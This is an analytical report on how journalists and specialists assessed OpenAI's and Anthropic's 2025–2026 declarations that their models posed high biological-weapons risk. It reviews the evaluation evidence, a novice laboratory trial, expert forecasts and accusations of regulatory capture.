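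Semafor also gave "designing a virus" as an example of the harm a novice might do, but the High threshold concerns known threats. Axios had tried to prevent this misunderstanding with its "Reality check" in June. OpenAI had separately tested whether the model could help create new threats. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, found that it could summarise published research on the subject but did not find that it helped significantly in designing new, workable threats.

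Both July headlines used the verb "warns". The word had suited the June blog post, which warned about future models, but it suited the system card less well, since OpenAI wrote the card mainly to report its tests and safeguards. Barak's posts were much closer to a warning, so Nolan, who built her story around them, had some justification for the word. Semafor cited no OpenAI source other than the system card.

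### August: the GPT-5 launch

GPT-5 came out three weeks after ChatGPT Agent. Of eleven news stories and columns about the launch, only Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) mentioned the biological designation, in a single sentence near the end labeled "Threat level". The reporter wrote that OpenAI was "proceeding as if GPT-5 ranks 'high'" for biological threats and had added safeguards. The words "as if" made this one of the most accurate short descriptions of any of the declarations.

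Several of the outlets that left it out had covered earlier declarations:

- Fortune had run stories on the biological risk in both June and July. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, wrote about competition, computing costs and OpenAI's revenue. She was not the reporter who had written the earlier two.
- SiliconANGLE had retold the Heidecke interview. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy* (2025) concentrated on coding and test scores.
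- Semafor had reported the July warning. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*, covered changes to the rules on what ChatGPT will answer, but not biology.
- VentureBeat had told its readers in May that the new Claude might help novices make biological weapons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* was long enough to include prices for six rival models and versions.

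The other six were BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, TechCrunch's *OpenAI's GPT-5 is here* (2025), AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025), The Verge's *GPT-5 is being released to all ChatGPT users* (Heath, 2025), and Ars Technica's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 free to all ChatGPT users* (Edwards, 2025).

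Most of these writers did discuss safety. They reported that GPT-5 made fewer things up, deceived users less often and flattered them less. Several explained "safe completions", OpenAI's new method of giving a partial answer to a risky question instead of refusing it. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, devoted its safety section to this method. The newsletter's author wrote that he had not yet had time to read the entire safety report.

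That remark probably explains much of the coverage. OpenAI had briefed reporters before the launch, and from that briefing they mostly quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, comparing GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. The designation was easy to find in the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, but a reporter could write a story from the briefing without opening the card. OpenAI also presented the designation as a repeat, beginning the sentence that announced it with "Similarly to ChatGPT agent".

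The eleven stories were hand-picked, are all in English, and date from launch day or very soon after. They include nothing from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times, and no television. Smaller outlets also have to be counted separately. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's much anticipated GPT-5 has finally arrived* did mention the designation, but reported that OpenAI had "no evidence" that GPT-5 could help a non-expert do biological or chemical harm. OpenAI had written that it had no definitive evidence, and leaving out that qualifier made the designation sound almost groundless. Semafor had instead made it sound better supported than it was.

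Comparing August with July is also a little unfair, because the July stories were about biological risk and the August ones were general reports on a very large product launch. A better test would count how many general reports on ChatGPT Agent mentioned its designation, and how many outlets returned to GPT-5 and biology later in August. The eleven stories show that launch coverage of GPT-5, OpenAI's most prominent model that year, rarely mentioned the designation. They are weaker evidence that reporters had lost interest since July.

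### From news to a standing line

OpenAI could still get a warning into a headline in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* followed much the same pattern as the June story. OpenAI gave Axios its report first, and a staff member, Fouad Matin, gave an exclusive interview. OpenAI again forecast that future models would reach High, this time for helping with cyberattacks, and again didn't say when. It also again announced plans to work with outside experts.

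The December forecast came with better evidence than the June story, which had no comparable figures for biology. OpenAI reported scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August, and the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. Matin also played down the immediate danger, saying that a well-defended system would catch the kind of prolonged brute-force attack he was describing "pretty easily".

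The headline was again firmer than OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI had written that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, and Axios turned this into a prediction that the models were "likely" to pose a high risk. Axios also reported that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological risk in June and then released ChatGPT Agent, "which did indeed rate 'high' on its risk levels". In August, Axios had written that OpenAI was proceeding "as if" GPT-5 ranked high and had compared this with its handling of ChatGPT Agent. Four months later, Axios dropped the "as if" and presented a precaution as a forecast that had come true.

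Coverage of the cyber warning suggests that reporters had not tired of declarations in general. In both June and December, OpenAI described a danger that was new to its list and offered someone to interview. In August 2025 it repeated an existing designation in a document published alongside a major product. Three cases are too few to show why coverage differed, but novelty and access to an interviewee explain it at least as well as boredom does.

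OpenAI kept applying the biological designation to its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update released on 6 August 2026, covers two models, Sol and Luna. The company treated both as High in biology and chemistry, "consistent with the previously released GPT-5.6 model family". The designation had applied to one product for paying subscribers in July 2025, but by August 2026 it also covered the new default model for people who use ChatGPT free.

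OpenAI also changed its reason for the designation. In the 2025 cards, it had said that it lacked definitive evidence and was being cautious, but in the 2026 card it cited test results. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, three of which it had also used on ChatGPT Agent. Each of the new models scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the four, and the company "therefore" continued to treat them as High. Neither model passed any threshold on the tests for the higher Critical level.

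There is no count of how many reporters noticed this card or the others OpenAI published after GPT-5. The designation would have been easy to miss because it appeared beside an identical one for cybersecurity, in an update mostly about everyday chat, health questions and protections for teenagers. But OpenAI now had more to report than in July 2025, when it made headlines with a designation it said it could not prove. The new scores did not prove the designation either, because they came from questions about laboratory work rather than trials with novices.

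## Did specialists think the evidence justified the declarations?

Specialists who assessed the declarations in 2025 generally thought the evidence fell well short of proving the danger but was enough to justify the safeguards. Sceptics objected that the companies had tested knowledge and written plans, whereas making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skill. In February 2026 researchers published the first large trial of novices working in a real laboratory. AI models from mid-2025 helped the novices much less than most experts had predicted.

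### What Anthropic measured

The most direct evidence behind ASL-3 came from the planning trial. Anthropic recruited participants in groups of 8 to 10 through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps such a project would need.

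The internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the internet-only group's, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. Every participant, with or without Claude, made mistakes that Anthropic classed as critical failures.

Anthropic gave the internet-only and Opus 4 averages a margin of 13 points either way. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, Opus 4 would have been over the limit. Results this uncertain are a poor basis for calling the model dangerous, though they are a good reason not to call it safe.

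Anthropic's other tests mostly measured the model by itself, and the results were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans, against internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Multi-step virology task 1, five attempts | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Multi-step virology task 2, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
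| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had chosen as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 on one virology task. Sonnet 4 scored between the two levels on both tasks, a range that Anthropic had said would require further evaluation. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, partly because Deloitte's experts found it about as helpful as the older Sonnet 3.7. Both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the weapons questions, although Anthropic distrusted the human grading. Another company could reasonably have used the same results to make a different decision about which models needed ASL-3.

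Few other companies had a comparable table. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials*, part of a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists a trial with human participants for Anthropic but none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies also used the Virology Capabilities Test, which became the most quoted evidence in the debate. According to Chow's TIME article *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, the test came from researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Its questions are about how to fix problems in complicated virology experiments, and often include a photograph to interpret. The researchers wanted questions whose answers depend on practical know-how and can't be found with a web search.

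In the version of the test Anthropic used, each question comes with several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists with PhD-level training and internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the virologists on such questions, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model. On the questions without images, the best score more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists.

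Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treated beating experts on this test as enough for a declaration, though the results understandably alarmed people. Both o3 and Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists, but OpenAI kept o3 below High and Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 under ordinary protections. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated because all its recent models had passed the human score, so the test could no longer help to clear any of them. Developers still use it, but the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which accompanied a new model in November 2026, describes it as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

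### Epoch AI: weak evidence, reasonable decision

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published three weeks after Opus 4 launched, Ho and Berg (2025) asked what tests like these can establish. The two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, checked what biological tests eight developers had published and found that four appeared to have published none.

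Like Anthropic, specialists found a low score on a test reassuring but a high score ambiguous, because questions with fixed answers leave out most of what goes wrong in a laboratory. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative than similar tests because it aims to test practical know-how, but they were still reluctant to infer uplift from its results.

Ho and Berg also questioned whether any model could have reached Anthropic's mark for significant additional risk in the planning trial. The mark was 5 times the internet-only score of 25 per cent, which would have required a score of 125 per cent. Anthropic hadn't published the grading scheme or said whether scores could go above 100. If they couldn't, the highest possible result was 4 times the internet-only score, and no model could have reached the mark, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative mark, a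 "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105 if it meant a gain of 80 points. Ho and Berg accepted that some details might help an attacker, but they didn't think the range of possible scores would.

One assessment concluded that existing tests "do not provide strong evidence" that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe, which it couldn't do.

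But by this reasoning, if the available tests can clear only weak models, every sufficiently strong model will end up under the stricter safeguards, whether or not it could help anyone make a weapon. A declaration therefore partly reflects the lack of tests that could clear a strong model. Ho and Berg recognized this, and said that reducing the uncertainty much would require harder tests, probably including laboratory trials.

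They also pointed out that developers rarely run one another's private tests. They considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. When one company makes a declaration and another doesn't, the difference may therefore come more from their testing than from their models.

### Adler: the alarm has gone off

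Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, was more worried. He wrote on the national security site Lawfare that developers had built these tests as an early-warning system, which "has now been triggered" (Adler 2025, *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*).

Adler wrote that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, but in the same paragraph he called Opus 4 the first model "to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons", which is more than Anthropic had found. A company that declares high risk whenever it cannot prove safety will do so early, and perhaps wrongly. Adler conceded that Anthropic might be mistaken, though he didn't think this likely or find it comforting. He also conceded that few people want to commit mass murder and that materials might be harder to get than knowledge.

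Adler's main argument was that other developers would soon release models that matched Opus 4, because Anthropic had no secret technique. OpenAI had previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it with a model that anyone could download. Adler argued that some developers would take fewer precautions, because precautions were voluntary. If one of them published its model's weights, no developer could keep safeguards on the copies.

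This argument about the spread of capabilities would hold even if Opus 4 were harmless. Its urgency depends on what a novice could do with an equally capable model that lacked effective safeguards. Nobody had good evidence about that in May 2025, but the laboratory trial that began a month later came close to testing it.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the case for acting before proof

Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence. She was impressed by a finding from OpenAI's consultations with experts that an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months. That gives the company time to notice, so it can look for patterns of use instead of trying to block every suspicious question.

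Teran praised the decision more than she examined the evidence for it. She didn't describe the test results or say what result would have made the designation unnecessary. Without such a threshold, a company could earn the same praise for any model. She examined the safeguards more closely, asking how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could catch misuse. She thought the main test of the protections would be their performance over the following months.

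In a later METR post, one of the people who ran the 2026 laboratory trial made a stronger case for acting early. Classifiers for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show that it needs them must either rush them out or delay the product. Using them early also gives the company time to make the model refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions. The post also recommends deciding beforehand which results would make reliable safeguards necessary, which Teran's account omits.

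### Plans on paper and work at the bench

None of these arguments addresses the sceptics' main objection, which is that even a very good written plan doesn't give someone the skill to grow cells or notice when they look unhealthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, because people acquire it through practice and find it hard to put into words. Ho and Berg acknowledged that the companies' tests barely measured it, and that virologists regard well-equipped laboratories as expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed".

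Some specialists thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of physical skill, since experts who discuss the risk from synthetic viruses don't treat such skill as the main obstacle. Quite a lot of people also already have access to a laboratory.

Anthropic replied in September 2025 with *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, which explains the ASL-3 decision by answering questions a sceptic might ask. The company argued that a model, unlike a website, can help a person in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. It added that cheaper DNA synthesis and ready-made laboratory kits had made materials less of an obstacle. It placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and said in a footnote that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was.

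Anthropic's only evidence on laboratory skill was a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference. But everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people believed.

The hint is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly admitted by calling the procedures fairly basic. If novices do well with a search engine, a model has little room to improve their results, so the finding weakens the case for uplift as well as the tacit-knowledge objection. Separating the two questions would require harder tasks and many more participants.

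Anthropic had promised such work in the Opus 4 system card, saying it had funded longer-term studies of laboratory skill. In September it said it was co-sponsoring a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The trial that came out the following February lists the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half of them studied biological subjects. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit Active Site, randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in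 Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

They had five tasks, which together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette
2. keeping human cells alive and growing
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a harmless virus of a kind that researchers use in gene therapy
5. measuring a quantity of RNA

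Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete tasks 2, 3 and 4. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). The models did help with some of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

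Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, too few to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the actual rates, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.3 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35.

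The top of that range is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was scoring plans for a whole weapon, while these participants did separate exercises with every material supplied. Still, Opus 4 was among the models they used, and the researchers had turned the safety classifiers off. This is fairly close to what Adler feared, amateurs using Opus 4 without safeguards, and eight weeks of access didn't make the participants competent virologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Real attackers might have more time and better tools, and they would have access to newer models.

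### The experts had expected more

In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) what the trial would find. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest to the actual result, with forecasts of 8 and 16 per cent.

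The virologists' forecasts, at 30 and 40 per cent, were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. They also expected AI to add proportionally less than the other groups did. A specialist can therefore think that amateurs are dangerous and still doubt that AI matters much.

Opinion changed only a little after respondents learned the result. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, respondents put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

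In the same month, a study of computer-based work found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The scores themselves were low. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, puts them at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. Taken together, the two studies found that AI greatly improved novices' answers on a computer but had too small an effect to detect on what they finished in the laboratory, as sceptics had predicted.

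### Bad hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offered another explanation. They reread the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method of joining them, a task that can be done entirely on a computer.

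The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the correct pieces, but many of them requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 56 had been ready, the success rate would have been 21 per cent. The models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

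This weakens the claim that poor manual skill explains the whole result. Manual skill is still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 failed, and people who picked the right pieces may have been more able to begin with. A model's better answers to old questions also don't show that a novice would get further in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Repeating the trial with current models would test whether they help novices more.

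A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had challenged the objection itself in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the term “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills. A beginner can learn to pipette or keep equipment sterile in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose undocumented experimental failures takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to harm mostly require the easy skills, so inexperience offers less protection than it seems to.

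The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, which surprised the researchers. But fewer than 7 per cent completed the three core tasks, so skills that are easy to learn separately may still be hard to combine. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022. Many people can therefore learn laboratory work, although most of these graduates had teachers.

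Automation may eventually matter more than the dispute over people's hands-on laboratory skills. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with breakdowns, and Turner notes that its creators did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

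### From novices to experts: CB-1 and CB-2

Developers release new models faster than trials of this kind can be completed. The Active Site team spent more than a year and $1.9 million on theirs, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR proposed running such a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

Anthropic, meanwhile, had largely turned to whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. This is covered by CB-2, one of two thresholds in the rewritten policy it introduced on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the trial paper. The other, CB-1, keeps the old novice threshold for known weapons.

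Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models as having the CB-1 ability. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the system card for one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, summarises this position as "likely crossed", which is much firmer than "cannot rule out". The Active Site trial can neither confirm nor refute that claim, because its participants used models from 2025.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold originally concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the policy, the test has been whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best scientist.

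In 2025 specialists questioned whether Anthropic had enough evidence to treat a model as above a threshold, whereas outside reviewers later questioned whether it had enough to treat Claude Mythos 5.1 as below one. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. Working from the public evidence, the reviewers agreed that it probably didn't, but they were unhappy with how the company had reached that conclusion. The decision depended mainly on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have understated what it could do.

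Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks. That year, OpenAI had let SecureBio independently assess its GPT-5.6 Sol model for biological risk before release.

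## Were the declarations read as competitive signalling?

The plainest suggestion in 2025 that a biological declaration was self-promotion came in a single sentence on a technology news site. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much better-known accusation against Anthropic that October, but he was responding to an essay on a different subject.

Critics tend to conflate three charges: that a danger warning advertises a powerful model, that it advertises a responsible company, and that it encourages governments to pass rules that a rich company can afford and its smaller rivals can't, which is known as regulatory capture. These charges need different evidence. A company could use danger to sell its models while lobbying against every AI law, and regulatory capture could work even if the danger were real.

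### Advertising the model, or the company

In May 2025, The Stack read the biology results for Claude Opus 4, decided that the risks looked low, and wrote that "a cynic would even be forgiven for wondering" about the marketing value of such warnings, given that Claude had more than 1,700 other models to compete with. The remark was specifically about the biological declaration, but it was an aside and gave no evidence about sales or motives. Anthropic's policy also required ASL-3 in cases of doubt, so marketing isn't needed to explain the declaration, even if the risks looked low.

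The charge came back in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 40 chosen companies. In *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'*, an article for Entrepreneur magazine, Small (2026) reported that critics thought it was "all a big marketing ploy". Perry Metzger, who chairs an AI policy group called the Alliance for the Future, said the hype had "spread like wildfire". Small also reported that Sacks was accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, which the article explained as "using safety warnings as a marketing strategy". That explanation merges two charges, because marketing works by impressing customers, while regulatory capture works only if legislators are worried enough to act.

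The Mythos dispute was mostly about hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, a claim the software's owners could check. In Small's article, the warning about biology came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher outside the company, who spoke of "biological weapons, chemical weapons, novel weapons we can't even envision". The headline attributed his last few words to Anthropic. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the company had made a wilder claim about weapons than anything in its 2025 declarations, and that the sceptics were responding to that claim.

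Not everyone was cynical about Mythos. In *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Bloomberg's editorial board called it a "public-spirited process" to withhold the model, brief the government and help companies fix the flaws.

It is easier to find people who credited the companies with being responsible than named critics who accused them of using biological declarations to look responsible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had praised OpenAI for setting an example with ChatGPT Agent, and in October 2025 the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though he was defending the company in general and his firm had invested in it. Caution evidently could improve a company's reputation, whether or not that was the motive.

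### What Sacks was answering

Sacks posted his accusation on X on 14 October 2025, nearly five months after the ASL-3 activation, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, a short Bloomberg item (Pietsch, 2025), quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

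The day before, Clark (2025) had published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes really are creatures. His examples were a new Claude model that sometimes seemed aware of being a tool, and AI systems that were starting to help build their successors. He mentioned bioweapons once in the talk, in a list of specific dangers he thought people in AI should discuss a bit less. He did not mention ASL-3.

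Sacks's complaint had some basis. Clark told his audience that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and urged the public to force AI companies to publish more data. Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of using fear to get laws passed would have seen this as confirmation. But Clark was talking about AI policy as a whole, not specifically the state laws Sacks was complaining about.

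*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies. Anthropic had also repeatedly opposed a federal proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years. Sacks argued that state laws would create a "patchwork" that slowed American companies in a race with China. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

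The suspicion also predates the declarations. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors. Anthropic activated ASL-3 three months later. The declarations may have strengthened the suspicion among officials.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary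 work.

This is a fairly good answer for startups, but a less complete one for companies that let anyone download their models. Anthropic's classifiers run on systems it controls, but a person who downloads a model can run it without classifiers. A law requiring such protection for every powerful model would therefore burden developers of open models most, including large companies that no small-company exemption would cover. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but it is not obvious what those rules would be for biological weapons.

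Sacks thought any licensing agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn, who sided with Amodei, pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier than small restaurants do, which is the part of Sacks's argument most relevant to the charge of regulatory capture.

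In the same row, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei had helped to turn the public against AI and that this was making business difficult for AI companies. If Baker was right, warnings are bad advertising for the industry, which weakens the charge that they are marketing, although they might still help Anthropic at its rivals' expense. Amodei replied that the public's distrust did not come mainly from warnings. He thought a fairer criticism was that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

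### What the companies wanted others to hear

Anthropic has been open about wanting its safety policy to influence other companies and governments. Its February 2026 account of the policy's history describes a "race to the top", in which competition pushes AI companies to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic had also planned that if a model reached an important threshold, such as the ability to help produce biological weapons, it would apply the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. People who read the declarations as competitive signalling are therefore right that Anthropic had rivals and regulators in mind, but this doesn't show whether it wanted to protect the public or burden its competitors, since both aims would lead it to address the same people.

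Anthropic believes the race to the top partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later added classifiers for biological weapons. The appeal to governments went badly. Anthropic could not say that its models had definitely passed the thresholds, and it concluded that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

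The caveat is some evidence against the idea that the ASL-3 declaration was meant to achieve regulatory capture, because a company that mainly wanted to frighten legislators would have done better to leave it out. But the company's chief scientist talked to TIME about terrorists and pandemics on launch day, and a legislator was more likely to see that interview than the system card.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, used the company's June 2025 forecast about biological risk to support American AI infrastructure, which OpenAI had a commercial interest in building. He told Axios that the growing power of the best models showed how important it was for the worldwide "AI build-out", and its "pipes", to be "really U.S.-led". OpenAI also wanted to work more with the American national laboratories and the government. Lehane was not asking for rules that would hurt startups.

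His remark has a reasonable argument behind it, because whoever runs the infrastructure can decide which safeguards the models on it must have. But OpenAI's forecast was about novices misusing its own future models, and American ownership of the data centres would do nothing by itself to stop them.

### Did the declarations cost enough to be believed?

Economists have a standard test for statements by people with something to gain. A message is informative if it costs more to send when it is false. A long guarantee on a washing machine is informative because a company that makes bad machines will have to pay for more repairs. If the benefit of being believed is *B*, the guarantee separates good makers from bad ones when

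*cost if true* < *B* < *cost if false*.

A guarantee can signal quality because it costs makers of bad products more, so only makers of good products find it worth offering. An expensive message that costs the same whether or not it is true shows only that the sender expected it to be worth the money.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described many of the burdens of ASL-3 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run and update them. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies offering Claude ran the same checks. The security work concentrated on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and Karnofsky worries that less glamorous defences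 suffered as a result. He is "pretty uncertain" whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort.

| Cost or gain to the company | What it consists of | Larger if the danger is imaginary? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: blocked customers | Refusals, complaints and requests for exemptions | No |
| Cost: computing | Classifiers checking questions and answers | No |
| Cost: security work | Limits on outgoing data, staff time taken from other defences | No |
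| Cost: being proved wrong | Embarrassment if later evidence clears the model | Yes |
| Gain: attention | Headlines about a powerful model | No |
| Gain: reputation | Praise for caution from customers, officials and specialists | No |
| Gain: influence | A stronger case for new rules or government work | No |

The declaration mostly fails the test as evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, because the classifiers would have blocked the same biologists and used the same computing power if the model had been harmless. Of the consequences in the table, only embarrassment depends on whether the model was dangerous, and Anthropic limited that risk by saying just that it could not rule the danger out. This caveat made the declaration more honest, but it also meant that the laboratory trial of February 2026, which found that novices gained little from AI, did not contradict the company.

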